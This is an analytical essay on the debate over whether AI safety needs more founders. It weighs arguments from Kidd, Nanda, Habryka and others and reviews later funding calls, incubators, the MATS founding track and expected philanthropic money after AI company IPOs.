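Nanda generally advises people to found an organisation only after some experience in AI safety. He argues that founders constantly make hard judgements and, unlike most junior employees, have nobody to defer to. They often get no clear signal when they are wrong, so the likely result is a mediocre organisation. He thinks this applies most strongly to research but also to field-building, and that most attempts to start groups in his own speciality look doomed. He therefore opposes loudly promoting founding to junior people. He also doubts that founders lack status, at least once they seem to have some momentum.

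Kidd answered that when he first invited Nanda to mentor at MATS, Nanda had published relatively few papers and had little experience supervising, yet he became one of the field's most influential mentors. Kidd believes founding, like research, is best learned by doing. The story is a good argument for taking chances on people, but it is weaker evidence about founding an organisation, because Nanda was already a researcher and MATS supplied the organisation around him.

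Kidd and Nanda disagree less than it first appears. Kidd said he hadn't been writing mainly for junior people, and he agrees that strong researchers should lead research start-ups. Nanda is happy for newcomers to work with an experienced co-founder, though he struggled to think of a successful organisation without one. Someone asked whether Apollo Research was an exception. One person replied by pointing to the experience of its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began, but another objected that this experience was outside AI safety.

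They still disagree about organisations that do no research. Kidd thinks their founders need no research skill and may learn best on the job. A commenter replied that an advocate has to know what to advocate and why, and that nobody should build a field they don't understand. Kidd granted that the best field-building start-ups came from people who had done similar work before, himself included, but suspected that the bar might be surprisingly low. Habryka thinks it is high. He thinks MATS's biggest problem is that almost nobody on its staff is a great researcher, and that this makes the programme harder to steer.

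*The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, by a Coefficient Giving staff member, argues that many recent or prospective hires at places such as Redwood, METR and Anthropic's safety teams would have more impact if they founded field-building organisations or joined them early. Those people would largely satisfy Nanda. In contrast, Austin, a speaker in *Podcast Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*, says he often meets very young students who expect a lot of money to arrive and want to help direct it. He would rather they started organisations or projects, since those become scarce when money is plentiful.

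Kidd also responds to the objection that great founders succeed without help. He replies that the start-up incubator Y Combinator has produced some great companies, that extra support is unlikely to do harm, and that it would help people who have no access to the offices where funders spend time. Y Combinator's record is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it picks promising founders, some of whom would have succeeded anyway. The point about access is stronger, and it fits Kidd's own experience of needing introductions. The risk of harm from extra support depends on how much damage a bad organisation can do.

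A disagreement about risk underlies this dispute. Kidd told Nanda that a healthy start-up ecosystem contains many small ventures, most of which will fail. If a failed venture loses only some money and a few years of work, the field can let people learn by trying. Habryka, however, thinks young founders in AI safety will by default build something that makes matters worse.

### Whom do founders end up serving?

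An ordinary start-up fails if nobody wants its product, but one commenter argued that AI safety non-profits answer to funders, AI companies and the San Francisco Bay Area's prestige hierarchy, which those companies largely control. Anyone hoping to build a large organisation needs support from the main funder, Coefficient Giving, whose outlook the commenter considered close to Anthropic's. Ambitious founders would therefore drift towards work that Coefficient Giving or AI companies already like. The commenter had more faith in "reluctant founders", researchers who start a team because they see necessary work they can't do alone, but doubted that Kidd's proposals would attract them.

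Kidd liked this comment and said MATS guards against the problem by putting divergent thinkers on the committee that chooses mentors, picking some mentors for variety, and requiring people to declare conflicts of interest. He expects a larger and more varied field to have less of this herd behaviour. That could happen if the field also gains more independent funders. If everyone still applies to the same funder, growth may just mean more applicants tailoring their proposals to its views.

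Austin argues on the podcast that many for-profit companies get more feedback from reality because they have to create something people will pay for. But customers may pay for a product that does little about catastrophic risk. Another commenter thought it very difficult to find ideas that both advance AI safety and appeal to venture capitalists, and expected people who tried to end up with ideas that sound nice but are useless. Kidd named Goodfire as a for-profit he likes and Softmax as one he probably doesn't.

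Habryka's main example was companies that build reinforcement learning environments, simulated tasks in which a model practises and earns rewards. He expected young founders to build environments vaguely related to safety and sell them to the big AI companies, where they would mostly make models more capable. Kidd knew of only two such start-ups with roots in AI safety, Mechanize and Calaveras, compared with about 150 organisations that promote safety. Habryka replied that the business had only just become profitable and offered to bet that there would be many more within a year or two.

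A third commenter defended the better environments, arguing that teaching models to lie less and follow security rules would make real misbehaviour easier to spot. The commenter also thought that such methods, done well, would more likely than not produce AI systems trustworthy enough to help with the harder problems. People who expect those methods to fail on much more capable systems have far less reason to want the environments.

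Critics also worried that founders would copy what already exists. One commenter agreed with Kidd that the field undervalues building things, but saw no point in a fifth company that tests models or a fourth that studies their inner workings. The commenter thought the best reason to found something is a problem that everyone else has missed, and that circulating pitches or asking investors for feedback would not reveal one. Kidd disagreed, arguing that feedback helps to expose gaps and that three or four sizeable testing organisations are too few for models with so many possible dangers.

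Kidd answers a related objection, that the field has too few good ideas to employ many more people. He lists research areas that he thinks could absorb them, including AI control, oversight of systems more capable than their supervisors, governance, and the safety of models that anyone can download. If ideas are the bottleneck, he would fund contests, residencies and other long shots in the hope that a few succeed. The list will convince people who already think those areas are promising. Gillen would probably count some of these areas among the easier problems, in which case more staff would not help.

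Cleo Nardo raised the most general objection to risk-taking. A start-up investor can lose only the original stake but can gain many times that amount, so a collection of risky bets can pay off even if most fail. In AI safety, Nardo argued, the possible harm is as unlimited as the possible benefit. If an organisation is equally likely to do 30 units of good or 30 of harm, its expected value for the world is zero, though the same bet would appeal to an investor who could lose no more than 1 unit. Nardo concluded that founders should be risk-averse, and pointed to the "unilateralist's curse", in which many people can each act alone and the most optimistic one decides, so harmful projects go ahead even if most people correctly judged them harmful.

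Kidd answered that a safety start-up would find it hard to do significant damage, because the whole economy is already pushing AI capabilities forward and one more small company adds little. He allowed for exceptions, mainly a new company building leading models or a toxic advocacy group. His answer holds for a typical organisation, but Nardo's argument is about rare and very large outcomes. If the founders of Anthropic and OpenAI count as AI safety founders, as Habryka suggested, then whether founders have helped so far depends mostly on one's view of those two companies.

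## What did Kidd propose, and what has been tried?

Kidd ends *AI safety undervalues founders* with four proposals:

- Podcasts such as 80,000 Hours' should interview more founders and field-builders, and someone should start a podcast or newsletter about founders.
- Careers advisers should treat founding and field-building as standard career paths. They should also give more prominence to incubators, programmes that help founders form a team, test an idea and raise money.
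- Funders should issue calls specifically for new organisations, with examples of projects they want someone to start.
- Shared offices should hold events for aspiring founders, and training programmes should set up networks that introduce them to advisers and funders.

Kidd tells would-be founders to apply to an incubator, circulate a one-page pitch, get feedback from the AI Safety Founders Network and apply to funding calls that accept organisations. He suggests talking to investors only when an idea has a plausible way of earning revenue.

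Some of what Kidd wanted already existed. He could point readers to a founders' network and to six incubators that he thought understood AI safety. Much of his complaint was that these had arrived late and had little prestige.

### Publicity and careers advice

Kidd has supplied some of the publicity himself. BlueDot Impact interviewed him about the need for founders on a podcast about how people came to work on AI, and he appeared on Into AI Safety in February 2026. These interviews are weak evidence of a wider change because Kidd made the proposal himself, and they don't show whether 80,000 Hours now interviews more founders, as he wanted.

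Kidd's criticism of 80,000 Hours' founder guide applies to the guide as it stood when he wrote. Ten months later, in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving recommended 80,000 Hours' job board to people who want full-time work, and its own new call for founders to people who are "ready to build something".

### Funding for new organisations

Marius Hobbhahn made a similar argument before Kidd in *There should be more AI safety orgs* (September 2023), writing that existing organisations were growing too slowly to absorb the talented people available. He had recently started Apollo Research and called the piece "certainly biased", since someone who has just founded an organisation believes there was a gap to fill.

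The grantmaker then responsible for technical AI safety at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) replied that the funder wanted to spend more and might support some new organisations, but that readers who started one would not necessarily find it easy to get funding. The grantmaker was the only person there working mainly on technical research grants, and had held off on an open call because nobody would have had time to handle the applications. Open Philanthropy had also found that new organisations, particularly those with young and inexperienced founders, often brought complications that other grants did not. It therefore set a higher bar for funding someone to start an organisation than for funding the same person's doctorate or career change.

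This supports Kidd's claim that the main funder was wary of new organisations, but Kidd points to a memo about dilution as the reason, while the grantmaker blamed a lack of staff and past trouble with new founders.

The funder's attitude was already changing around the time Kidd wrote. The head of its AI governance and policy team published *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects* to recruit people who would headhunt founders. The post uses the name Coefficient Giving, adopted in November 2025, and sets a deadline of 7 December, so it probably came out within a few weeks of Kidd's essay. According to the post, most of the desirable activities have no significant project working on them, mainly because funders receive no promising applications. The gaps included better systems for reporting AI incidents, technology for verifying international AI treaties, and policy work in neglected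 countries.

That is more direct evidence of a shortage of founders than anything in Kidd's essay, because it comes from the organisation with the most money to spend. But it still depends on what the funder considers promising, and Kidd's point about references applies too.

In September 2026 Coefficient Giving opened Project Tailwind, which it calls its first call for founders. The launch was probably early that month, since the announcement refers to spending in August and the funder last edited the home page, *Project Tailwind* (2026), on 9 September. In *About Project Tailwind*, Coefficient Giving points out that aviation has accident investigators, medicine has trial regulators and finance has independent auditors. It argues that AI needs similar institutions and that institutions need founders. It wants "philanthropic founders", people who will build useful things that markets won't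 provide.

Applicants can ask for three sizes of grant, which the funder describes in Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Stage | Amount | Usual length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-seed | $200,000 to $2 million | 9 to 18 months | Develop an idea, build a team and test the approach |
| Seed | $2 million to $20 million | 18 to 36 months | Launch an organisation and expand it |
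| Scale | $20 million to $200 million or more | No set length | Back a world-class founding team, or expand an organisation with a strong record |

Pre-seed applicants don't need a legal entity, and they can return for seed money after three months if the idea is going well. Budgets can include competitive salaries, which addresses Kidd's complaint that research pays better. A commenter on his essay wrote that creating one's own job takes more financial security than many people have, and the salaries may help with that too. Coefficient Giving will consider for-profit companies only if they are public-benefit corporations, a legal form that commits a company to a social purpose as well as profit.

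The funder discourages people who can't commit considerable time over several years. It also thinks some projects belong inside an existing organisation that already has the expertise, relationships or scarce resources they need, and it will consider funding a new team there instead. It strongly recommends talking to people who may already be working on the problem. These policies partly address the critics' worry about founders duplicating others' work.

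Coefficient Giving does not list prior work in AI safety as a requirement. It is keen on research expertise, but also on people who have built security-critical systems, founded companies, run events or shown that they can identify talented people. This approach is closer to Kidd's view of founders than to Neel Nanda's, and much less cautious than that of 2023.

Tailwind closely resembles the call Kidd asked for, including a list of projects the funder would like someone to start. But the launch announcement doesn't credit him, and the funder had its own reason to launch Tailwind, since it was short of good applications.

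The same announcement mentions two large grants to new ventures, both of which Coefficient Giving approved before Tailwind opened. It gave $160 million, its largest AI safety grant ever, to Resolution, an alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, and it approved that grant 12 days after the first conversation. These grants show that the funder had become willing to make big, quick bets on new organisations, but they did not come from the open call. Irving was already a well-known safety researcher and Tsimerman has a Fields Medal, so neither faced the trouble with references that Kidd describes.

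Existing organisations have benefited too. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, $68 million over three. Kidd's description of funders as averse to growth no longer fits the largest one. It may have been out of date when he published it, because Coefficient Giving gave Redwood $36 million that same month, according to Smith (2026) in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*.

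### Events, networks and incubators

Tailwind also includes parts of Kidd's fourth proposal. Coefficient Giving is working with other organisations on pitch days and workshops, paying a bounty for successful founder referrals, and launching a talent scout programme. Scouts could help people who have never met a grantmaker, provided the scouts know people the funder doesn't.

The easiest evidence to find about incubators is a list of organisations they helped to start. In a comment under *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd said he was particularly excited by Halcyon Futures, which had helped to launch Goodfire, AIUC, Lucid Computing, Transluce, Seismic, AVERI and Fathom. That is a substantial output for one incubator, but Kidd didn't say how many of the seven would have started anyway, and launching an organisation doesn't necessarily reduce risk. Oliver Habryka was much more pessimistic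 about all seven. He offered to bet on how they would turn out over five years, with a small panel of trusted outsiders as judges. Even if Kidd had accepted at once, the bet could not have been settled before late 2030.

Catalyze Impact and Seldon Lab raise the same difficulty. The many applications to Catalyze that Kidd mentioned show demand for help with founding, but they don't measure what its founders achieve afterwards. The number of incubators is still growing. Austin Chen announced a newer one, Surplus, for software projects in effective altruism and AI safety, alongside the recording of *Austin and Oli on funding and incubating projects*.

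### MATS starts training founders

MATS ran its first Founding & Field-Building track from 28 September to 4 December 2026. MATS's *Founding and Field-Building* describes ten weeks in which fellows build and launch something new with weekly guidance from mentors, with a possible extension of six to twelve months. Fellows received $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel. According to MATS's *Find your fit in AI safety research*, the track will run again in winter 2027 as one of seven tracks, in a cohort lasting about twelve weeks.

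The track is for prospective founders, field-builders, general managers and "high-agency generalists", meaning people who can take on varied work without much direction. MATS says that high-impact organisations are "increasingly bottlenecked by management and scaling", that there are more promising ideas than managers who could lead them, and that money is growing faster than the field can use it. Kidd's essay made a somewhat different case, which was mainly about employing more researchers.

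Mentors come from organizations including BlueDot Impact, Halcyon, Resolution and Eleos AI, which studies the possible welfare of AI systems. Fellows' work depends heavily on their mentor. One mentor in San Francisco offers two half-hour meetings a week and expects fellows to spend the first week or two choosing a project and the rest of the time carrying it out. Halcyon wants founders to arrive with rough ideas but says it does not expect a refined pitch.

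Other fellows will mostly help organisations that already exist. Halcyon's priority for generalists is matching thousands of people in its contacts database with companies it has backed. Eleos wants generalists who can run events or otherwise add to its capacity. Another mentor offers work on headhunting, large research prizes and operations for an alignment team. The track therefore trains both founders and the managers and organisers many employers say they need, so counting all its graduates would overstate the number of new founders.

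The first cohort finished only in December 2026, too recently to have a meaningful record. Its results can later be compared with those of other MATS alumni. *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship*, the programme's call for applicants, reports 527 alumni, nearly all of whom joined to do research, and more than 30 initiatives founded by alumni. If the founding track adds much, its graduates should start organisations at a far higher rate. Even that comparison would overstate the track's effect, because the track admits people who already want to found something.

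MATS has a separate route for founders of research organisations. Its new Residency, which starts in early 2027, includes an Incubation track that lasts six months to two years. Every team on the track needs at least one person with research experience or proven research ability, which fits Kidd's view that researchers should generally lead research organisations.

### Are grantmakers scarcer than founders?

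Some grantmakers think people in their own role are in shorter supply. Julian Hazell, who had recently left Coefficient Giving, estimated in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work. He expected them to be directing more than $1 billion a year soon, or roughly $17 million to $33 million each.

A team leader at Coefficient Giving made the argument at length in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post from May 2026. According to the post, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but very few people can find and check suitable projects. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. If Coefficient Giving hires one person fewer, that money usually sits in an account for another year.

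The diagnosis overlaps with Kidd's because grantmakers can produce founders. In active grantmaking, the funder's staff identify a gap, design a project to fill it and recruit someone to lead it, instead of waiting for applications. They then help the founder start quickly and on a large scale. The team leader reported strong success with this approach but did not say how many organisations it had produced.

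It also takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications, and Coefficient Giving closed one of its open calls to make room for it. This complicates Kidd's third proposal, because an open call for founders takes time from the same staff who could be looking for them. The strain on staff shows in Tailwind, where Coefficient Giving warned applicants that it did not expect to answer every submission and might stop accepting them if too many arrived.

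One commenter on the May post doubted that money was stuck and named five organisations, including METR, Apollo and MATS, that could each use another $10 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder than Coefficient Giving, hires temporary grantmakers who move millions of dollars to such groups after a month or two of work. If that work is easy, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and if it is hard, the smaller fund may be doing harm.

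The team leader replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want money from other donors, have better uses for a first $10 million than for a second, or be waiting for a review. The team leader also expected most of the new recruits' time to go into strategy and active grantmaking. This makes the claim more convincing, because a funder can give more to METR without many extra staff, but it needs people with time and knowledge to work out which organisation is missing and who should run it.

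Hiring junior staff solves only part of the problem. The team leader said recent graduates had done well as grantmakers, but that Coefficient Giving could take on only so many before it needed more experienced managers. John Teichman of MATS found the same obstacle at research organisations.

Another option is to let more people outside the big funders make small grants. *Regranting in 2026* describes one such grantmaker, who paid a researcher to spend five weeks studying AI consciousness instead of applying for jobs. A year later the researcher founded Eleos, which has since raised more than $2 million. This is one success, picked by people who favour the method, but the grant cost little and didn't need a large funder to approve a new organisation.

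### The money that may be coming

Anthropic's IPO in November 2026 could make founders and grantmakers even scarcer relative to money. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. A month earlier, Olson (2026) predicted in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the Anthropic and OpenAI IPOs would create the world's largest charitable organisations.

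Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith that the new giving might come to around $40 billion a year. AI safety would share that money with every other cause, including global health and animal welfare. The estimate assumes that both companies go public and that donors spend 10% of their new charitable assets each year. Even 1% of it would be $400 million, more than Coefficient Giving committed to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2025.

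Coefficient Giving says it is seeding organisations now partly because hiring and planning take time, and it wants them to be ready to use this money well when it arrives. Donor money supports Kidd's argument about timing better than the venture capital he cited, because donors can pay for work that no customer would buy. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* also expects money to arrive faster than anyone can absorb it, but asks whether people have become "too myopically obsessed with the idea of talented operators".

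The money may not last, either. A week after the flotation, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading AI companies were to lose some 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person Chen consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and would have guessed 10% or more. Chen suspects the field's older donors are heavily invested in AI as well, so a crash could hit most of the field's funding at once. A Tailwind seed grant lasts 18 to 36 months, so an organisation that starts on one now could need its next grant just after such a crash, as many young organisations did when FTX collapsed in 2022.
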